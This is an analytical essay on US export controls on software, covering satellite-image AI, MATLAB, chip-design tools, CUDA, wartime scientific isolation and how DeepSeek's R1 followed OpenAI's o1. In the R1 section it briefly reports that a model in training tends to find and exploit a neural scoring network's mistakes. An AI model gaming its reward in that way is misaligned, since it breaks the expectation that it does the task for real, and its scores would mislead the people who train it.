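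BIS extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022, without changing the definition. The government had submitted its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement on time, but the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and their limited meetings in 2021 left too little time to discuss it, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The agency planned to try again in 2022. To keep the control beyond three years, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS would have had to determine that national security or foreign policy required it, and publish the decision.

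That seems not to have happened. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table of these temporary controls, lists 6 January 2023 as the date the software would come off the control list unless BIS acted. A copy checked in June 2026 still had that date and recorded no amendment after January 2022. BIS's *Published 2023* (2023), its list of rules for the year, contains no extension either. The software's entry is still in the table, but so is one for an epoxy resin whose date passed in 2016. The control therefore almost certainly lapsed after three years. Wassenaar's members probably never adopted it, since BIS should then have given the software a permanent entry.

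After the control lapsed, the software was classed as "EAR99", the category for items that are subject to the regulations but not on the control list, so sales to companies on the Entity List generally still needed a licence. It is unclear why BIS let the control lapse. Officials may have decided that foreign programs were good enough, or that restricting particular customers would be enough and would cost exporters less. They may also have failed to persuade the other Wassenaar members.

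Neither the original rule nor the 2022 extension records how many exporters applied for licences, which buyers BIS refused, or whether any foreign project fell behind, so the delay the control caused is unknown. A state with software engineers, satellite photographs and people to label them should have been delayed no longer than it took to assemble and test a substitute, and it might already have had one. A small foreign agency that wanted to buy a finished product had more to lose. As with encryption, the control could have limited who used the capability without slowing a major power much. Because it applied everywhere except Canada, many affected buyers would have been in friendly countries.

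### Flynn's two kinds of software

In a paper published in February 2020, a month after the rule, Flynn divides AI software into general-purpose libraries for building many kinds of system and application-specific programs that do one narrow task. He compares a library to a machinist's shop that makes specialised tools, each for a single purpose. The library produces nothing useful until somebody supplies the data for a particular job.

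Flynn argues that export controls cannot stop the libraries from spreading. Most are already public, and the companies that make them want as many users as possible because outside developers improve the code for free, new employees arrive already knowing it, and the company can sell related products. A company that gives its software away has no reason to spend money on preventing copies. The publication exemption strengthens this part of the argument, which holds only while companies choose to publish, because a developer that keeps a new library or model secret has a reason to guard it.

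Flynn also argues that controls on general-purpose software would harm the country that imposed them. Much of the field's work happens in open online communities, and he compares a restricted American researcher to someone mailing encyclopedias to colleagues while the rest of the world uses Wikipedia. Lower profits would reduce private research just as China was subsidising its own industry, and Flynn shares Matheny's worry about losing foreign researchers. He adds that researchers would resent the rules. OpenAI, then a research non-profit, faced an outcry in 2019 when it held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, even though it had released the software and much of the dataset. Google had earlier withdrawn from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI, amid activism in the AI community.

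These examples show that many researchers valued openness and that some distrusted the military, but not how many would emigrate or how much research would stop. The predicted harm also depends on how broad the control is. A licence requirement for ordinary machine-learning libraries could disrupt thousands of laboratories, while 0D521, read narrowly, affected a few products and the people who worked on them.

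Flynn is more favourable to controls on application-specific programs. These are expensive to make, and their owners earn money by selling them, so the owners already try to prevent copying. His example is the data-analysis company Palantir, which charged many thousands of dollars per user. He also thought that restricting tools for surveillance and censorship might *improve* relations with AI researchers, many of whom cared about civil liberties.

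A licence requirement is easier to enforce when the software's owner guards its copies, but a rival can still write its own version with the free libraries that Flynn says nobody can withhold. A country with its own satellites may also have the images it needs.

Flynn argued last that existing rules already covered the application-specific programs worth controlling. He cited entries for software designed to develop, produce or use controlled goods, the controls on crime-detection equipment, and the munitions list for militarily sensitive data. Yet BIS had just put satellite-image software into a series reserved for items that no existing entry described, so the claim in its simplest form was wrong for this program. But Flynn also allowed for "natural extensions" of current approaches aimed at particular uses and users, and the temporary series was eight years old. The government already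 had the powers it needed, even though its list had a gap. He thought new controls would do more good on chip-manufacturing equipment.

The 0D521 software also fits awkwardly into his two categories. It worked only on geospatial data, but the user could train it to find different kinds of object, such as lorries or houses.

The distinction has become harder to draw since 2020, because a single general model can now perform many tasks that once needed separate programs. A developer may sell access to such a model as a finished product and guard it as closely as Palantir guards its software, or release the weights and encourage everyone to build on them. Flynn linked general purpose with openness and narrow purpose with secrecy, but the developer's choice about release now matters more than how many tasks the model can do.

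A task-based definition like 0D521's would probably miss these models. Someone could ask a general model that accepts images to point out the lorries in a photograph, without marking any samples or training a network, so the model would lack at least two of the four functions. The model would also be hard to describe as "specially designed" for satellite images. Cooley's *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis*, another law firm's note, says the term can sometimes catch software merely capable of a controlled use, but that this depends on the facts, including what else the software is for. A general model has many other uses. It may still find fewer lorries than a specialised detector, but where it is good enough, a buyer no longer needs the product that BIS controlled.

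## Engineering and chip-design software denied to Chinese users

A competent team could probably rebuild the satellite-image program from free libraries. Supporters of software controls have stronger examples in engineering and chip design. Much of the mathematics in these fields is in textbooks, but universities and companies still pay for a handful of commercial products. Since 2020 the United States has cut some Chinese users off from these products, in one case for less than six weeks.

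### MATLAB at two Harbin universities

MATLAB, made by the American company MathWorks, is a programming language with many add-on tools for numerical work, such as filtering a radar signal or simulating an aircraft's controls. Harbin Engineering University and the Harbin Institute of Technology lost access to it in June 2020, after BIS put both on the Entity List. According to the copy of the list in the University of Georgia's *Export Control*, the listing covered every item subject to the export regulations. MATLAB was one of these items, though the rule, in the Federal Register (2020), did not single it out.

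Lew and Xue report in *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software* that a spokesman for the Harbin Institute of Technology could not say how many students or subjects losing MATLAB would affect. Students told the reporters that they had other options, including open-source software. The obvious ones were GNU Octave, a free program that runs much MATLAB code unchanged, and Python with its numerical libraries. Both are close substitutes for basic calculations, and both use LAPACK, the free library that MATLAB uses for much of its matrix arithmetic.

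MATLAB's add-ons are harder to replace. In Simulink, engineers draw a system as connected blocks, simulate it, and generate code for the real controller from the same drawing. A laboratory may have years of work stored in such models, and Octave can't run them. Someone has to rebuild each model in another program and check that it behaves the same way, which takes time even when all its equations are public.

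Xiang Ligang, the head of an industry association, predicted that the MATLAB ban would inconvenience researchers in the short term, do them no lasting harm and encourage a move to Chinese tools, according to CGTN's *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities* (2020). He made this forecast within days of the ban and had reason to play down the damage, and CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster.

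According to Peking University, the Harbin ban led Lu Tiao, a mathematician there, to join a colleague in developing a Chinese alternative to MATLAB. A Chinese company, Tongyuan, sells another called MWorks, which can run scripts written for MATLAB, and has promoted it at both Harbin universities since 2022. Half of MWorks is based on Julia and half on Modelica, both open languages developed largely outside China, so its programmers did not have to start from nothing.

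Replacing MATLAB in the classroom has taken longer. *机械工程设计分析中MWORKS替代MATLAB的教学改革探索* (2026), a Chinese paper on switching a mechanical engineering course from MATLAB to MWorks, still says a domestic replacement is urgently needed. Its proposals include changing the course and how lecturers teach it. One course is weak evidence about a whole country, but it suggests that some teachers were still working out how to switch six years after the ban.

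Some listed universities may never have lost access to the software. In *Another Chinese school dodges US software export controls*, Lew reported on tender documents showing that Beihang University in Beijing had obtained MATLAB through third parties in China. The university had by then been under American restrictions for almost twenty years. A trade lawyer told Lew that an export licence seemed unlikely but possible, and that sanctioned organisations often bought through intermediaries.

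It is harder to tell whether the ban reduced research. Lu and Xiao (2025), in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, collected more than 350,000 joint papers involving seven Chinese universities with defence ties, including the two in Harbin. Papers with other Chinese institutions kept increasing until 2023, while papers with Americans declined after 2019. Lu and Xiao link the decline to the Entity List, but they date the Harbin listings to May 2019, a year too early. The decline therefore began before the Harbin universities lost MATLAB, and visa refusals and the pandemic may also have contributed. Lu and Xiao describe their findings as preliminary and do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

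The paper counts rule out a general collapse in research, but a laboratory can publish as many papers as before while its engineers spend months converting models. The ban clearly made extra work for some users, but how long it delayed any particular project is unknown.

### The chip-design rules of 2022 and 2025

An advanced chip has billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its calculations, and engineers need electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) placed export controls, effective 14 October 2022, on EDA software "specially designed" for chips with gate-all-around transistors.

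In transistors of this family, a part called the gate switches a current on and off in a thin channel. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Manufacturers need this design to keep shrinking transistors at the generation they call 3 nanometres and below.

The United States had acted alone in controlling satellite-image software, but the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed to this control in December 2021. Both controls raised the same trouble with definitions. The bureau thought that the capabilities of some EDA programs might make them particularly suited to gate-all-around circuits. But it acknowledged that it can be hard to establish whether a program was "specially designed" for such circuits, because the answer may depend on proprietary information. After writing the rule, the bureau asked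 the industry which features mattered.

The restrictions of May 2025 were much broader. BIS sent letters to the three main suppliers, the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA. According to Cadence's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to investors, its letter of 23 May required a licence for two general categories of EDA software and know-how whenever a party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. A Chinese company designing a washing-machine chip now needed the same permission as one designing an AI processor. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use.

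Synopsys (2025) announced on 2 July that BIS had withdrawn its letter of 29 May with immediate effect. Cadence received the same news that day, 40 days after its own letter. Siemens also restored full access and support, according to Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China Amid* (2025), which linked the reversal to improving trade relations. BIS had cited military risk to justify the requirement, but withdrawing it so quickly suggests that the government was also using it to bargain.

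### From a textbook to a working chip

Engineers first describe in code what the circuit should do. This description, called the register-transfer level (RTL), specifies how data move between storage elements at each tick of the chip's clock. A series of programs then turns it into a file of shapes for the foundry, the factory that makes the chip. The shares in the table are estimates from *EDA Market Primer*, an industry analysis by Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026).

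| Step | What the program does | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Turns the RTL into logic gates | Synopsys Design Compiler, 84–85% of the market |
| Place and route | Positions the gates and draws the wires between them | Synopsys Fusion Compiler and Cadence Innovus |
| Timing check | Calculates whether signals arrive soon enough | Synopsys PrimeTime, over 90% |
| Physical check | Tests the layout against the foundry's rules | Siemens Calibre, over 85% |

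The basic algorithms for all four steps are public. So is some complete code: American researchers give away a set of tools called OpenROAD that goes from RTL to a finished layout. The timing check shows why this doesn't give a rival an equivalent product. For a signal to pass correctly from one storage element to the next, its delays must fit within one clock period *T*:

*t*(launch) + *t*(gates) + *t*(wires) + *t*(setup) ≤ *T*

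The first term is the time the signal takes to leave the first element, and the last is how long it must hold steady before the second element records it. At 3 billion ticks a second, *T* is about 333 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Adding the four terms is easy, but it is hard to know their values for billions of wires and gates made on one particular factory's production line.

Much of that information comes from the foundry in a process design kit, a set of files that describe its transistors, the delays in its gates and wires, and the shapes it can manufacture reliably. A rival that knows every algorithm in the program can still lack this data, which the program needs. Kundojjala and colleagues report that a 3-nanometre process has more than 25,000 design rules, and that engineers must check the timing under 20 to 30 or more combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and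 temperature. Foundries develop these kits with the EDA suppliers, starting about 24 months before production.

The tool's predictions must also match how the finished chip behaves. If it underestimates the delay on a 333-picosecond path by 5 per cent, the signal may arrive 17 picoseconds late, and the chip will fail at its intended speed. The customer finds out only after paying to manufacture it. At the most advanced processes, a second attempt costs $50–100 million and takes another 6 to 12 months, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Foundries therefore specify which checking tools customers must use before sending a design for manufacture. A new supplier has to persuade the foundry to approve its tool, and then a customer to risk a chip on it.

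Approval is hard to win without experience, because many faults in such a program appear only when somebody uses it on an unusual design. Each customer who reports one helps the supplier fix it for everyone. The American company Mentor Graphics, now Siemens EDA, showed how hard these accumulated fixes are to replace. It was the largest EDA supplier in the late 1980s, when it decided to rewrite its entire product. The new version came out years late, in 1992, and was slow and full of bugs. Cadence overtook Mentor in the meantime. A Chinese company working from published papers would lack the old code and the knowledge of customers that Mentor's engineers had. The episode shows why good algorithms are not enough, but Kundojjala and colleagues' conclusion that no start-up can build a rival platform from scratch is too strong for a company with state funding and a protected home market.

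A working copy also loses value over time because each new manufacturing process brings new design rules. Under current subscriptions, customers who stop paying lose access altogether, and suppliers enforce this with licence keys. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes how Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Russian firm Mikron could still download Cadence software after BIS had listed them. Most of the downloads were useless to them because they lacked the keys.

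A supplier can use a key to block only customers it recognises, or is willing to recognise. The same order covers 56 deals between 2015 and 2020 in which Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a military university and one of the Entity List's clearest targets, under the alias Central South CAD Center. The customer's address did not exist but closely matched one on the university's campus. In 2015 an employee emailed colleagues to warn them to be careful about what they called the customer, because the subject was "too sensitive." The goods and know-how were worth about $45.3 million, of which software sales made up only $2.6 million. Most of the rest was specialised hardware for testing chip designs and ready-made circuit designs.

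### What the suppliers lost and what Chinese firms replaced

The three suppliers' shares of the world market in 2024 add up to 74 per cent in figures from the market research firm TrendForce. Kundojjala and colleagues put the combined share at more than 85 per cent, including a simulation company that Synopsys bought in 2025. In China the three had more than 70 per cent of the market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

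Synopsys suspended its financial guidance on the day it received its letter. Its revenue from China, excluding the simulation company, fell by 22 per cent in its 2025 financial year. The letter did not cause all of this decline. Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs* reports a 29 per cent fall in the latest quarter Synopsys had then reported, which ended in April, a month before the letter.

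Synopsys shares had their worst day on record in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suffers Worst Rout Ever After Trade War Hits Sales* (2025). Revenue from ready-made circuit designs fell 8 per cent to $428 million, while sales of the design tools themselves grew. The chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said the restriction had made customers hesitate over long-term investments, according to Digitimes, but he also blamed problems at a major foundry customer. Cadence received nearly the same letter but reported in *Exceeded Q2 Guidance for Revenue & Non-GAAP EPS* (2025) that growth elsewhere more than made up for the restrictions. It raised its forecast for the year, and its Chinese revenue grew faster in 2025 than it had predicted.

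These figures show what the control cost American companies, not how long it delayed Chinese ones. An advanced chip takes 12 to 24 months to design, so losing access for a few weeks could have delayed a project that was about to go to the foundry but barely affected one that had just begun. The suppliers' disclosures don't show that any Chinese chip came out late.

Chinese suppliers had been growing for some years by then. The largest, Empyrean, doubled its share of the Chinese market from about 7 per cent in 2020 to about 14 per cent in 2023, according to the industry website SemiWiki, which credits the *Financial Times*. Huawei said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above. Foundries elsewhere had reached 14 nanometres almost a decade earlier.

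The gaps in Chinese tools are mostly in digital design and at the newest processes. TrendForce reports that Empyrean invested in S2C, a Chinese maker of systems for testing chip designs, to fill gaps in its digital tools and eventually cover the whole design sequence. Empyrean had earlier tried to buy Xpeedic, another Chinese toolmaker, but the two could not agree on terms. TrendForce, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Chinese suppliers still fall short most in tools for gate-all-around transistors.

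This pattern fits how the tools develop. A Chinese foundry can give its data to a Chinese toolmaker, test the results and approve the tool, but only for processes that the foundry runs. A toolmaker without a partner that makes gate-all-around transistors has nothing to check its estimates against. The pattern also makes the effect of the 2022 rule hard to isolate. Controls on manufacturing equipment restrict what Chinese foundries can make, so Chinese toolmakers might have fallen behind at the newest processes even if Synopsys could have sold freely.

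### Whether denial builds up a competitor

Critics argue that these controls give Chinese suppliers customers they could not otherwise have won. An engineer who can buy the best tool has little reason to try a worse one, which then never gets the users and bug reports it needs to improve. If the controls block the best tool, the engineer has to use the domestic one and helps improve it by reporting its bugs.

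Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found that Chinese firms did more research after a 2007 American rule restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses. BIS had dropped some products from its draft list, so the economists could compare Chinese firms that had imported controlled products with firms that had imported only dropped ones. The firms that had imported controlled products increased research spending by 49 per cent and patent applications by 41 per cent relative to the others. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products applied for more than four times as many related patents as before.

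The same study also shows that imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by 55 per cent, so the affected firms did not replace everything they had lost. More patents do not mean that a firm has caught up. The comparison is imperfect because BIS chose which products to drop based partly on their military relevance and whether other countries sold them. The study covers physical goods, which, unlike EDA software, do not depend on constant updates.

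Research on the Entity List points the other way. Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling*, found that listed Chinese firms produced fewer and weaker patents, although firms that already had many patents suffered less. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in listed firms' research spending. These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, since a listed firm can do worse while its Chinese suppliers do better. The Entity List cuts one company off from many American inputs at once, whereas the 2007 rule cut many companies off from the same products, which created a market for anyone who could supply them.

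If this account is right, the May 2025 letters should have helped Empyrean, since they affected every chip designer in China. Synopsys's management said "the companies we cannot sell to are looking for alternatives", usually Chinese ones, and Cadence warned investors that customers might already have found replacements. But Empyrean's share had doubled before the letters, with government backing, and BIS had put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024. Digitimes reports that a state-owned company then became its largest shareholder.

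The critics' argument is strongest for older processes, where the domestic tools are nearly good enough and mainly need more customers. TrendForce also expects American restrictions to speed up substitution there. At the newest processes a guaranteed market is less useful, because more customers cannot make up for missing foundry data. A control that lasts a few weeks is too short to hold up most designs, but it still seems to encourage substitution, because every Chinese customer learns that the supply may stop again.

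### Free frameworks and a free program tied to a chip

AI developers mostly build their models with general-purpose libraries called frameworks. Flynn argued that export controls could not stop these libraries from spreading. The two best known are PyTorch, from Meta, and TensorFlow, from Google. Anyone can download, read and change their code, which the publication exemption covers. They require no key that a supplier could withdraw and contain no secret foundry data.

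Chinese companies built their own frameworks, but this is not evidence that anyone had been unable to get PyTorch. Baidu released PaddlePaddle's code in 2016, before any of the American controls on AI software, so those controls cannot be why Baidu wrote it. Huawei released MindSpore in 2020, the year after BIS listed the company. Huawei may have wanted its own framework in case it lost access to others, but it also needed one that worked well with its Ascend chips.

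CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips, is also free to download, but it is much harder for a rival to use. Developers can write the same PyTorch program for different chips, but each chip needs its own low-level routines to run the program quickly. Multiplying two tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*n*³ operations, or 137 billion when *n* is 4,096. A chip that can do 100 trillion operations a second could finish in 1.4 milliseconds. If a badly written routine leaves the chip waiting for data nine-tenths of the time, the same job takes 14 milliseconds, and the buyer would need ten chips to do the work of one. Nvidia's engineers have spent years writing fast routines for its chips, and those routines do not run on Huawei's.

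The government can therefore make CUDA useless to a Chinese company by denying it the chips, without controlling CUDA itself. Companies that already own Nvidia chips, or can rent them, keep the full benefit of the software. Everyone else needs a substitute, such as Huawei's CANN. To match CUDA, Huawei has to write fast routines for each new chip and for the many operations that models use, and fix the faults that developers find. In August 2025 it announced that it would open-source CANN, which would let outside programmers help.

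CUDA also gives Chinese developers a reason to keep buying from Nvidia, because switching means rewriting and retesting code that already works. Denying them Nvidia's chips removes that reason. Developers who have to use Ascend chips will find faults in CANN and report them to Huawei, as EDA customers do with their suppliers. A chip control that hampers these developers now may therefore also help Huawei improve the software they need to work without Nvidia.

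## Two cases in which the research was withheld: science after 1914 and reasoning models in 2024

In the cases so far, the rival could read the research and lacked only a finished program. If rivals can rebuild a program quickly because they can read the research, a rival who can't read it should fall further behind. Export controls don't test this directly because they exempt published work. Two other events come closer, though neither was an export control. The First World War kept scientists in each camp from reading the other camp's journals, and a boycott also isolated them. In 2024, the American company OpenAI released a new kind of language model and chose not to publish how it had trained it.

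### Journals that arrived 500 days late

Before the war, the German chemistry journal *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* reached the Harvard library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, calculated these delays from the stamps that librarians put on each issue. The British journal *Nature* took 27 days during the war, up from 10. A German physics journal also reached the University of Heidelberg late, but the delay was much shorter than at Harvard, so trouble at German publishers explains only part of the Harvard delay.

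Scientists also met far less often. They held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies, and until 1925 they kept Germans out of about half or more of all international conferences. The boycott formally ended in 1926.

Iaria and colleagues first checked whether all this changed what scientists knew. They examined the citations in papers from 160 leading journals. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to research from home. Most likely scientists had not seen the new work. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy out of patriotism, they should also have stopped citing the enemy's prewar papers, and they did not.

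It is harder to show that they did worse science as a result. Output fell almost everywhere during the war, for many reasons, so comparing output before and after would prove little. Iaria and colleagues therefore compared fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that had not. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to frontier research were to work from countries that became the enemy, mainly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, but the biochemists lost much more of what they had been reading. The economists made this kind of comparison across countries and fields, using data from 1905 to 1930 on 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914.

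In the main estimates, frontier research means the most-cited 1 per cent of papers in a field. By these estimates, American biochemists published 33 per cent fewer papers per year after 1914, relative to biologists. Physicists in Italy, who had depended unusually heavily on frontier research from the enemy camp, published an estimated 55 per cent fewer, relative to a field that drew its frontier research entirely from home.

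Iaria and colleagues also measured new ideas by counting words that had never before appeared in the title of a paper, such as "isotope" and "magnetron". The cut-off scientists introduced fewer of these words, and fewer that later appeared in American patents. Before the war, a scientist in a field like biochemistry had about a one in a thousand chance of publishing work worthy of a Nobel nomination in a given year. That chance fell to almost zero by their estimate, though the estimate is based on only 234 nominees.

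Losing access to the top 1 per cent of papers did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 or 5 per cent, and the most productive scientists lost the most. If the same holds in AI, a rival gains most from a small number of papers, and a developer that withheld only its best papers could do much of the harm of a general ban on publishing.

Several things limit the study's support for that conclusion. The scientists lost journals and personal contact at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each mattered. Scientists who had relied on *friendly* foreign countries also seem to have published less, though the fall was about half as large. That smaller fall could be chance, but so could the difference between the two falls (*p* = 0.136). The difference is much clearer for the top 3 per cent of papers under the strictest statistical controls (*p* = 0.007). Neither excluding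 chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, nor allowing for war deaths changed the main result. But the affected fields had not recovered by 1930, even though German journals were reaching Harvard almost at their prewar speed by 1927. The isolation may have done lasting damage, or something else may have been holding those fields back.

The study also measures output in papers, and a one-third drop in a field's papers can't be converted into a number of months behind. The main estimates pool both camps, so they don't show which side fell behind. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and the American biochemists who lost so much belonged to the camp that imposed the boycott. A country that cuts scientific ties to slow a rival also gives up what it was learning from that rival. This effect on development at home is the second factor in the Export Control Reform Act.

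### What papers leave out

Contact with people who have done the work may matter as much as reading about it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser from a published design. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one. Often the builders didn't know which details mattered, so they could not have written them down. Collins called this kind of know-how tacit knowledge.

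Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995, based partly on interviews with American designers. They argued that designing a bomb takes judgement that people learn by working with experienced designers, and that this skill could be lost if nobody practised it, even if every document survived.

AI research probably depends less on such knowledge than lasers do. A laser builder has to make a physical device from a description, while a computer can run published training code as written. But the code contains only the choices that worked. A team that wants to improve on it, or to run it on ten times as many chips, still has to learn which choices fail.

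### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In these steps it can try one approach, find a mistake and start again. It was much better at mathematics and programming than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and that results kept improving with more training and more time spent on each answer. But it did not publish the training procedure, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning.

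DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of comparable ability, about four months later, and published both its weights and its method. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company started from a language model it already had, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. The training repeated five steps:

1. Pick a question whose answer a program can check. A mathematics problem has a final number, and a programming task comes with tests that the code must pass.
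2. Have the model write 16 separate attempts.
3. Give each attempt a reward for a correct answer and another for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
4. Score each attempt against the rest of its group.
5. Adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, while limiting how far any one adjustment can go.

The score in step 4 is

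score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question, and only the reward for a correct answer counts. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one scores −1. If only one attempt were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct attempt would score +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs questions that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

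Group relative policy optimization compares a model's attempts with each other, so it doesn't need the second network that an older method, proximal policy optimization, trains to predict how well an attempt will do. That network is usually about as large as the model itself.

Guo and colleagues also decided not to use a neural network to score answers on reasoning tasks, because a model in training tends to find and exploit the scoring network's mistakes. Their method therefore works well where a simple program can check whether an answer is right, and much less well for writing.

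DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without worked examples of reasoning to imitate. The training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. DeepSeek tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers, it solved 86.7 per cent, far more than the average human competitor. The first version of the paper, in January 2025, had given 71.0 per cent for single attempts. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September.

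R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, further training on general tasks and a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, but its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following everyday instructions, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. So nearly all the gain in mathematics came from the simple procedure above.

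### Why it took only four months

**Earlier publications** gave DeepSeek most of what it needed, and it already had a suitable training method when OpenAI withheld its own. OpenAI researchers had published proximal policy optimization in 2017, and Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models do better when prompted to write out their steps. DeepSeek's researchers had published group-relative scoring in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. Junxiao Song, who proposed it, also introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics, according to the contributor list in Guo and colleagues' paper.

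Knowing that it could be done probably helped too. A large training run is risky, and OpenAI's announcement showed every competitor that this one had worked and that a bigger one would work better. DeepSeek put a preview of a reasoning model online in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. It had either started before OpenAI's announcement or moved very fast afterwards, and no public record shows which.

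**Local talent** is harder to weigh. Some people believe that China has an advantage in AI talent, and take DeepSeek's success as a sign that it can train its own researchers. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, disputes that advantage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. DeepSeek had about one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Researchers who return from American laboratories with tacit knowledge are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for Chinese progress. They could still matter in particular companies, since a few well-placed people can teach a whole team. Qian mentions the head of Moonshot AI and Tencent's chief AI scientist as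 prominent returnees.

It is disputed whether DeepSeek's R1 was trained on o1's outputs. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' answers, but did not publish the evidence. In September 2026 three US security agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). As reported, that accusation is about Chinese developers in general and doesn't establish whether R1 was trained on o1's outputs.

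Guo and colleagues write that they trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly, but deny deliberately adding such text in the last phase of that training. This denial covers only the base model and does not establish where every later training example came from. But o1 had been public for only about three months when DeepSeek released V3, so most of the OpenAI text on the web probably came from older models. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning, so anyone copying its outputs would have got the answers and a summary, without the steps that R1 had to learn.

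The results for R1-Zero are the best evidence that copying was not essential. If the paper's account is accurate, the model made its large gain on AIME by practising on questions with known answers, before the researchers added any examples of readable reasoning. DeepSeek could have used o1 to save time elsewhere, for instance in preparing questions, but the published method is enough to explain the main result. University groups soon used that method to get similar gains on small models.

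Earlier publications and DeepSeek's own staff therefore seem to explain most of the speed. The example of o1 seems to have contributed less, though how much is uncertain. Nobody can observe when R1 would have appeared if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

The four months also understate OpenAI's lead in one way, because they measure the gap between public releases. OpenAI had the model for some time before releasing it in September 2024, and had announced a stronger one, o3, by the time R1 came out.

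After 1914, American biochemists lost access for years to a large part of a foreign literature and nearly all contact with the scientists who wrote it, whereas DeepSeek lacked one recipe and could read almost everything that had led up to it. Withholding only the last step of a long public line of research does little to slow a well-prepared rival. The First World War study suggests that withholding the whole line would slow a rival far more, though it would also hurt the side that withheld it.

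### How far behind Chinese models are

By 2026 several organisations were estimating how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones, or a closely related measure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which explains its method in some detail, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

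*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, here from 16 sets of tests and 35 models. CAISI then draws one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and measures the lag as the time between them. V4 came out close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 scored 800 points on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model tested, scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so this gap multiplies them by about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

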